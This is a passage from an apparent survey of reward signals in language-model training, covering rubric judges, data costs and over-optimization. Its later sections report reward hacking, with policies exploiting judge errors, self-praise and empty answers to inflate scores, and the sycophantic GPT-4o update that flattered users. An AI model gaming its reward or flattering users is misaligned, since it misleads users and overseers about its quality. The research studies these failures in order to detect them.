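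Models also interpret the same document differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 400,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%. Twelve leading models of the time differed substantially on over 70,000 of the requests.

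Disagreement about one company's rules is more telling than differences between companies, which each have their own rules. The researchers gave three strong models the full text of OpenAI's published specification and asked whether particular responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time, and their kappa was 0.42. Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same wording. The requests were designed to be difficult, so agreement on everyday requests is probably much higher, but contested moral questions are among the difficult ones.

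### Grading the reasoning instead of the conclusion

A developer who does not want to pick a side could reward a model for how it reasons about a dilemma rather than for the conclusion it reaches. *MoReBench* (2025) introduced a test of 1,000 dilemmas built on this idea. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a sign of affection. In others, an AI system has to act by itself, such as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

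The project recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all. The criteria cover whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, explains how it weighs them, gives usable advice and avoids recommending anything harmful or illegal. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, and a second expert reviewed every list. When two experts checked responses from three models against the criteria, they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. This suggests that people who disagree about what to do in a dilemma can still agree on whether a response meets a specific criterion, such as taking a friend's feelings into account.

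In MoReBench-Theory, a smaller set of 150 dilemmas, models must reason within one of five moral theories. Models did best with Kant's duty-based ethics and Bentham's utilitarianism, averaging about 65%, and worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58%) and Gauthier's contractarianism (57%), which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people.

The models' scores for written moral reasoning on this test had little correlation with their success on checkable problems or their popularity with users. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 across competition mathematics, programming, difficult expert questions and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the response they prefer.

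The evidence for this is weaker than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They tested only 14 models, so the observed correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true one from about −0.36 to 0.67. They also had to grade full reasoning for some models and summaries for others, because some companies release only summaries. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their reasoning and so met more criteria. The weak correlation may therefore partly reflect how much reasoning each model displayed. The study also compared finished models, so it cannot show how training a particular model on mathematics would affect its moral reasoning.

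### Applying RLVR to moral dilemmas

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether contested questions need a different kind of training. They turned *MoReBench*'s criteria into a training reward. They expected methods designed to preserve variety to do best, because a dilemma can have several defensible answers, but the results contradicted this.

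The reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response meets, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones. It runs from −1 to 1. Using GPT-5 to judge every rollout would have cost too much, so the team had GPT-5 grade a varied set of answers and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of verdicts for the main dilemmas and 69% for the theory-based ones.

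The team then trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with five algorithms. PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, all try to make the expected reward as high as possible. FlowRL instead tries to match the probability of each response to its reward. If two very different answers score equally well, a FlowRL policy should produce both about equally often, whereas a reward maximizer gains nothing from keeping both. The table gives the average score over eight responses to each dilemma:

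| Training | Qwen, main dilemmas | Qwen, theories | Llama, main dilemmas | Llama, theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO had the highest score in every column. Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning does not inherently need algorithms that preserve diversity, and that standard RLVR methods work on it.

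The table supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Every method raised the scores substantially, so RLVR can train a model to satisfy experts' criteria for moral reasoning, at least as a model judges them. (If the small judge also produced the final scores, which the paper does not specify, some of the gain may come from learning that judge's quirks.) But FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four columns, and the reward maximizers' scores differ more from one another than DAPO's do from FlowRL's. The ranking may depend more on the details of each algorithm than on the difference between maximizing and matching.

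An average score also cannot measure the diversity of answers that FlowRL is designed to produce. Eight copies of one good answer get the same average as eight equally good answers from different moral traditions. FlowRL is designed to include some lower-scoring answers, so a method that only maximizes the score starts with an advantage on this measure.

### Whether the rubrics create the agreement

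Zhang and colleagues explain their result by proposing that good moral answers resemble one another more than good mathematical answers do. For each of several questions, they took 500 high-scoring responses, converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and plotted the results in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, the mathematical solutions form several clusters, while the moral answers form one.

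They also compared responses to a dilemma about a fashion blogger. A brand has sent the blogger a poor-quality dress and expects a positive review in return for career opportunities. They printed two responses each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six list the stakes, go through the pros and cons of two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand.

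Six plots and one dilemma are a small sample, and the plotting method, t-SNE, does not reliably preserve distances between clusters. The more serious problem is that the moral reward restricts the content of a response more than the mathematics reward does. The mathematics reward checks only the final answer, so a solution can use algebra or geometry and score the same. To score well on the moral reward, a response has to raise most of 20 or more specific points, and a program that compares meaning will rate responses that raise the same points as similar. The experiment may therefore have measured how detailed the criteria were rather than how much good moral answers vary.

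*MoReBench* presents near-equal average scores as evidence that its rubrics do not favor either side of a dilemma, but the averages would be close even if every rubric strongly favored one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, each group would argue for the favored one about half the time. If each rubric gave 0.8 to the favored conclusion and 0.3 to the other, both groups would average about 0.55. Detecting this kind of bias requires measuring the gap between the two scores within each dilemma.

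The choice of dilemmas also matters. The blogger's problem has a sensible solution that most people would accept, so it is more like a question on which experts agree than a question about assisted dying. Similar answers to the blogger's problem are therefore no evidence that people's answers would converge on questions that divide them.

Both explanations could be tested with the same materials. Researchers could sort the high-scoring moral answers by what they recommend and count how many different recommendations remain after training, with a separate count for dilemmas on which the experts disagree. They could also grade the mathematical solutions against a list of 20 required steps. If those solutions also clustered together, the concentration would come from the rubrics.

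## What human preferences, written criteria and automatic checks cost

Every source of reward has a fixed cost, which the developer pays to build it, and a running cost, which comes with each rollout it scores. If the fixed cost is $F$, the running cost is $c$, and the signal scores $N$ rollouts before it needs replacing, then scoring one rollout costs on average

$$\frac{F}{N}+c$$

The three signals divide the bill differently:

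| Signal | Fixed cost | Cost of scoring each rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Collecting human comparisons and fitting the model to them | One pass through the reward model |
| Rubric | Writing criteria for every prompt | One or more calls to a judge model |
| Correctness check | Writing problems, answers and tests, and building any software the tasks need | Comparing answers or running code |

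Whether the reward comes from human preferences, written criteria or automatic checks, the developer also pays to generate the rollouts and update the policy. For long tasks, this can be the largest expense.

### The price of a comparison

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one made by a strong language model at less than a cent. The gap was smaller in 2023. Using that year's prices, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label when the task was to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. A person had to read about 304 words, and Google's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words. GPT-4 read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning twice, once with the summaries in each order, because the order can affect a model's choice. The estimate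 leaves out annotator training, experts' higher pay, and the work of setting up AI labeling.

AI can label preferences for much less money than people can, but its labels may be unreliable. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, puts the cost of having three annotators judge one pair of responses at ¥6.3, or roughly 90 US cents. GPT-3.5 could rank nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so human labels for the same prompt would cost about ¥227. (The paper gives ¥150, which doesn't match its price per pair.) When people checked a sample of the AI labels, only 58.6% were right.

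The team then had the model check final answers against an answer key on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy to 68.4% and the price to just ¥0.35. Training on the original labels had reduced the share of the policy's responses that satisfied evaluators, but training on the improved labels and some added safety data increased it. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current judges, but the low price of the better labels also depended on existing answer keys written by others.

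The price per comparison also leaves out the cost of unused data. Lambert describes a small contract with a data company that costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons each week. The first weeks go largely to calibrating the instructions, and developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. A team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

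### The price of expert criteria

Rubrics take more skilled labor per item. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article, follows a former content marketer who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data written by professionals. The recruiter had advertised copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. Each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

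Specialists earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October.

The client also pays the data company's margin. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by the technology news site The Information. Clients therefore pay about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches an expert. A three-hour task would cost the client about $200 at the copywriter's rate and $1,800 at the attorney's.

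Because of these prices, researchers often have models write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for about 40,000 questions, which would have cost $8 million at $200 each. Using a model saves only the labor of writing criteria, since their best model-written rubrics still drew on experts' reference answers.

### What an automatic check leaves off the bill

Comparing a number with an answer key costs almost nothing, so correctness checks can look free. The cost lies in producing tasks that are worth checking. Around January 2026, Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training environments, for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI:

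| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely as much as $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for practice | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |
| Contract with one laboratory | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

A task costs about as much as the estimate above for three hours of expert work on a rubric. Much of the work is also similar, since an expert has to decide what counts as success and write it down. Mathematics problems are cheaper because they need only a checkable answer, not simulated software.

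A copy of an application can serve hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, the copies come to several million dollars.

Builders revise a grader many times after the first draft to remove ways of earning the reward without doing the task. If the model never solves a task, another person may have to attempt it without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. One worry was that contractors would use language models to do the work, so a laboratory would pay the rates for human work and receive AI-generated data.

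Then there is the computing power for the rollouts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this for long software tasks. They assumed 500,000 tokens per rollout, 64 rollouts per task, and $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's model Grok 4:

$$0.5 \times \$15 \times 64 = \$480$$

Using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. They concluded that laboratories should spend a few thousand dollars building each task, because a cheap, uninformative one would waste the computing power.

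The three run Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, and their assumptions push the estimate up. The $2,400 was a projection for a year ahead. The rollouts they were seeing in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would have made the total $480. They also took the group size of 64 from DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 for R1-Zero, which would cut either total by three-quarters. And they used the price customers pay for tokens, which includes the seller's profit. Still, a rollout of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50 by this method, more than a cheap human comparison, while a chat reply of 1,000 tokens costs 1.5 cents. Human labels are therefore a large part of the cost of training on chat and would be a much smaller part for long tasks.

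RLVR can also take a lot of computing power. Lambert reports that the Allen Institute for AI continued its best reinforcement learning run on the 32-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, those roughly 113,000 GPU-hours would cost about $340,000, not far below the price of Lambert's small preference contract. Developing a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times as much computing power as the final few runs, whichever reward it uses.

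Companies can pay a provider to train a model on their own tasks. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of core training time for o4-mini, a small reasoning model. The customer still has to prepare the tasks and decide how to grade them.

### One budget

Suppose a developer can either buy 100,000 human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, or have a language model grade every rollout against a rubric. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the price of such grading on HealthBench, the test with criteria written by physicians. They trained with 120 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, so 100 steps produce 96,000 rollouts.

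| Purchase | Unit price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human comparisons, low price | $1 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 human comparisons, high price | $10 | $1,000,000 |
| 100,000 AI comparisons | Under $0.01 | Under $1,000 |
| Grading 96,000 rollouts with Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 per thousand | About $12,800 |
| Grading 96,000 rollouts with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model | $0.45 per thousand | About $43 |

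Opus used about four times as many tokens as Gemma because it judged one criterion per call and reasoned at more length, while Gemma judged up to three at once. The rest of the 300-fold difference in cost is due to the price per token. Plesner and colleagues used Opus only to evaluate finished policies, so the table compares the graders' prices but not the quality of models trained with them.

A developer can also run the small judge on its own hardware. On one H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, Gemma grades a rollout in about half a second, or all 96,000 in 14 GPU-hours. Training the 8-billion-parameter policy takes about 24 GPU-hours, so even a small judge can increase the computing power that a small run needs by more than half.

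The costs in the grading rows are low mainly because they leave out writing the rubrics. Plesner and colleagues could use existing rubrics because HealthBench came with them. At $200 to $1,800 per rubric, a developer without them would pay between $720,000 and $6.5 million to cover the same 3,600 training conversations, which is more than most of the range for the human comparisons. Having a model write the rubrics would remove almost all of this cost, but there would no longer be a guarantee that they reflect what experts value.

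These totals don't reflect a reward model's ability to score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen, whereas a rubric usually covers one prompt. Adding 10,000 new prompts to the training set requires no new labels if the prompts resemble the old ones. Having people write rubrics for them would cost at least another $2 million.

### Why a reward model gets cheaper with use, and why its labels age

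The comparisons are a fixed cost, so the price per rollout falls as the reward model scores more of them. If 100,000 comparisons cost $100,000 and serve a single run of 96,000 rollouts, they cost about $1.04 per rollout. Over ten such runs, that falls to about 10 cents. Opus costs 13 cents per rollout however many it grades. Leaving aside the rubrics and the small cost of running the reward model, the comparisons become cheaper than Opus after about 750,000 rollouts, or eight runs. At $10 per comparison, that takes 7.5 million rollouts. Even at $1 per comparison, it would take more than 220 million rollouts for the comparisons to become cheaper than Gemma.

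Large training runs reach some of these numbers. R1-Zero's training involved scoring about 5.3 million answers. At the HealthBench prices, grading that many would cost roughly $700,000 with Opus and $2,400 with Gemma. Spread over the same number of answers, the human comparisons would cost 2 to 19 cents per answer.

This arithmetic holds only if the reward model stays accurate, but it becomes "stale", as Lee and colleagues put it, when the policy's responses drift away from those that annotators compared. For example, if the early comparisons were mostly between a clear answer and a muddled one, they help little in choosing between two clear answers once the policy always writes clearly.

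The old labels are still accurate for the texts that people read, but the current policy writes different texts. Developers can collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model, as Meta did repeatedly for Llama 2, with 14 stages of data collection by Lambert's count. Each round restarts $N$, the number of rollouts that share the cost of the labels. If the labels last for only one run of 96,000 rollouts, human preferences cost $1 to $10 per rollout, which never falls to the cost of the frontier judge.

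Data companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a laboratory can't always postpone a delivery when its model is late. Lambert warns that preference comparisons a team can't use promptly often go stale, wasting the money spent on them. Example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't have this problem because they don't depend on the current policy's outputs.

Lee and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of an aging reward model by having a language model score each rollout directly, from 1 to 10, during training. On summaries, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time (56% after adjusting for length) to one trained with a reward model fitted to the same small model's labels. This method removes the one-time work of building a reward model but requires the judge to score every rollout, and the judge's fixed biases remain.

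A checkable task stops being useful once the policy nearly always solves it, even though its answer key remains correct. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks once the success rate reaches about 70%. Simulated software, such as a copy of a website, stays useful for longer because developers can write harder tasks for it. SemiAnalysis describes these copies as one-time purchases that laboratories reuse for later models.

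### Whether human preferences are the bottleneck

Total spending on human data is large and growing, but company accounts don't show how much of it pays for preferences. The article in 凤凰网 says that AI companies have paid billions of dollars to have professionals define good work in their fields. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody, who is Mercor's chief executive and has an obvious interest in this being true, also argued that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. The investment is evidence that investors expect the demand to last, but it doesn't show how much of that demand is for preferences, because Mercor also sells evaluations, criteria and training environments.

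The largest laboratories still spend far more on computing power than on human comparisons. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. A million dollars' worth of comparisons is about 0.005% of that $19 billion. The choice is different for a university group, and Lambert notes that many new teams skip human data and rely on AI feedback or existing reward models.

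For checkable targets, developers need well-built tasks, reliable tests and computing power more than human preferences. Paying annotators to compare two solutions adds little when a program can check which one works. Human labor is still scarce here, but developers need it to create tasks rather than to compare answers.

Where experts largely agree, the cost of judging answers depends on how much of their standard they can put into words. If they can state most of it, as with drug dosage, they can spend a limited number of hours writing reference answers and criteria, which a model can then use to make millions of cheap judgments. AI labels can sometimes replace human comparisons too. In Lee and colleagues' study, evaluators liked policies trained on AI labels about as much as those trained on human labels, for both summaries and helpful conversation. That does not show that AI labels would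 work for literary prose, where ordinary readers and trained writers prefer different texts. Lambert reports that companies still regard human preference data as a major competitive advantage, but they publish too little to show how much it improves their models.

Human preferences are probably a bottleneck for the parts of quality that experts recognize but can't describe, more because suitable judges are scarce than because they are expensive. A large laboratory could afford 100,000 comparisons by practiced readers at $10 each. But it would have to find enough of these readers, keep them from handing the work to a chatbot, and bring them back each time the policy changed.

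On contested questions, collecting enough answers is comparatively cheap. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the share who favor legalizing assisted dying to within about three percentage points. At $1 to $10 per judgment, that costs at most $10,000, plus the cost of recruiting a representative group. Ten times as many people would narrow the margin to one point. However many judgments are collected, someone still has to decide whose views should count, and whether a 60% majority should determine nearly all of a model's answers.

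## How learned rewards and language-model judges fail under training

A reward model or a language-model judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still fail during training, because training favors high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

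### A rising score and a falling one

Tracing over-optimization precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They treated its score, the "gold score", as true quality. The large model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

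The proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The same thing happened with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and simply keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

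$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The first formula is a parabola, so quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

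Larger reward models and more comparisons raised peak quality and reduced the later decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than guessing. A KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping the run early and did not improve the trade-off. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality. Selecting for higher proxy scores then still raises quality on average, though by only half as much as it raises the score. For quality to decline, the proxy must be wrong in a different way on the unusual responses that score highest. Better averaging of noisy labels therefore cannot remove the problem.

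More data does help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule for the best achievable improvement over the starting policy, given $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$:

$$\text{improvement} \;\sim\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution, the best of $m$ random responses exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, so it cannot be used to identify a response much better than the best of $2M$ random ones. Letting the policy drift further than about $\log M$ does not improve it further and risks over-optimization.

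Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8. By this rule, a thousand times as much data allows twice the divergence and about 41% more improvement. At $1 per comparison, the extra data would cost $999,000. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results. The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. It does not cover the common practice of collecting new comparisons from an improved policy, which may work better.

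### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces sycophancy in a model update partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Such ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account does not establish how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its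 explanation an early assessment.

The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal that the new reward used, so a model trained to please users in the moment was bound to do well on it.

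In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxy predicted the gold model's scores inaccurately. The thumbs-up data may have recorded what users liked quite accurately, but OpenAI wanted a model that served its users' interests, and more ratings of the same kind would not have brought the reward closer to that goal. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to block launches over behavioral problems even when the metrics are good.

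### Judges that credit what is not there

A judge using a rubric answers narrower questions than whether users like a reply, which should make such failures less likely. But the judge may still credit a criterion that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

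They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical questions in some runs and science questions in others. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but only for evaluation. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

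| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On ordinary responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel on about four in five criteria. But by the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was for criteria that no panel member thought the response met. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, the share of new credit that the whole panel rejected again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

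These percentages cover only new credits, not the whole response. The share can rise because errors increase or because real improvements run out while errors continue. The panel's overall score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Training against a poor judge improved the model at first, and most of that improvement remained. But the training judge's score kept rising throughout, so it could not show when to stop training.

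The researchers had a language model describe why the training judge went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something the response only implied as if it were stated. In 29%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but did not make the specific claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but they fell into the three groups in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

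The panel is not a perfect reference. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with scores near 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. When GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong, so part of the strong judge's 15% to 28% may not be error. Mistakes by the panel are less likely to explain the rise under the weak judge.

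### Rubrics that leave out what matters

A strong judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the same model before this training. When the panel members judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

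| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The weighting of the rubrics helps explain this growth. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric authors can list the facts that a good answer should include, but they can't list every false or pointless thing that an answer might add.

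Responses that met more of the inclusion criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was no larger. A policy can therefore lower the quality of an answer just by adding claims, since each one has some chance of being wrong. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether adding penalties to the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

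The panel's preference for the original model is also partly due to its instructions. Even judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to pay special attention to factual correctness. They were also told to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it described the trained model's main fault to the judges before they compared any answers. No doctors or patients compared the two models' answers. The panel preferred the original model in all four runs, though the trained model still won 37.6% of the comparisons in the run where that preference was weakest, science with the strong judge.

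One way to close such gaps is to search for them before training. In *Rubric Armor* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only the name of the city, and so miss an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can repair only the gaps that the attacking model finds and a third model recognizes as serious.

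### Which flaws training exploits

A judge may have many flaws, and training does not exploit them all. To study one flaw at a time, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge. The reward went up by 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus but did not use it in training. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and tried four features on each.

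In six of the eight runs, the policy came to rely on the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. This took between 68 and 478 steps. The researchers related the number of steps to an odds ratio measured over the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good response had the feature divided by the odds that a poor response had it.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
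|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings and similar phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that were about as common in good responses as in poor ones spread early. Self-praise was initially more common in poor responses, so the reward for doing the task well discouraged it, and it spread much later. A judge can therefore have a bias for hundreds of training steps without visible effect. Once self-praise spread, it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy ended at 36.1, below both its starting score of 42.8 and the 47.4 it reached without added bias. Blessings in the instruction task and the special format in the health task never spread, perhaps because responses there almost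 never contained them.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to make a forecast. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a language model as the only judge of whether each answer matched the reference. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer. For the forecast, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced each type of empty response by the rate at which the judge accepted it.

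Suppose 4% of the policy's responses contain one type of flaw, and the judge accepts 25% of them. Another type appears in only 0.3% of responses, but the judge accepts 90% of those. With 256 responses per step, the judge rewards the first type about 2.6 times per step and the second about 0.7 times. Training should therefore exploit the first type sooner, even though each response of the second type is far more likely to fool the judge.

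This product identified the first flaw to be exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone identified it in six runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an answer that receives an undeserved reward may be the only one rewarded in its group. GRPO then gives that answer a large advantage.

To predict how a judge will hold up in training, the developer therefore has to sample from the policy as well as test the judge on a fixed set of bad answers. The forecast covers only the first flaw, and in several runs a flaw that the judge accepted more often took over later. Lyu and colleagues also had to fine-tune the policy on empty responses, because the original model produced them too rarely. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Their judges compared short answers with a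 reference, so the method is still untested on essays or advice, where listing the possible flaws in advance would be much harder.

### Slowing the decline, or stopping in time

If a policy exploits a criterion because satisfying it earns the same reward at every step, varying the criteria should reduce the exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded test responses every 20 steps.

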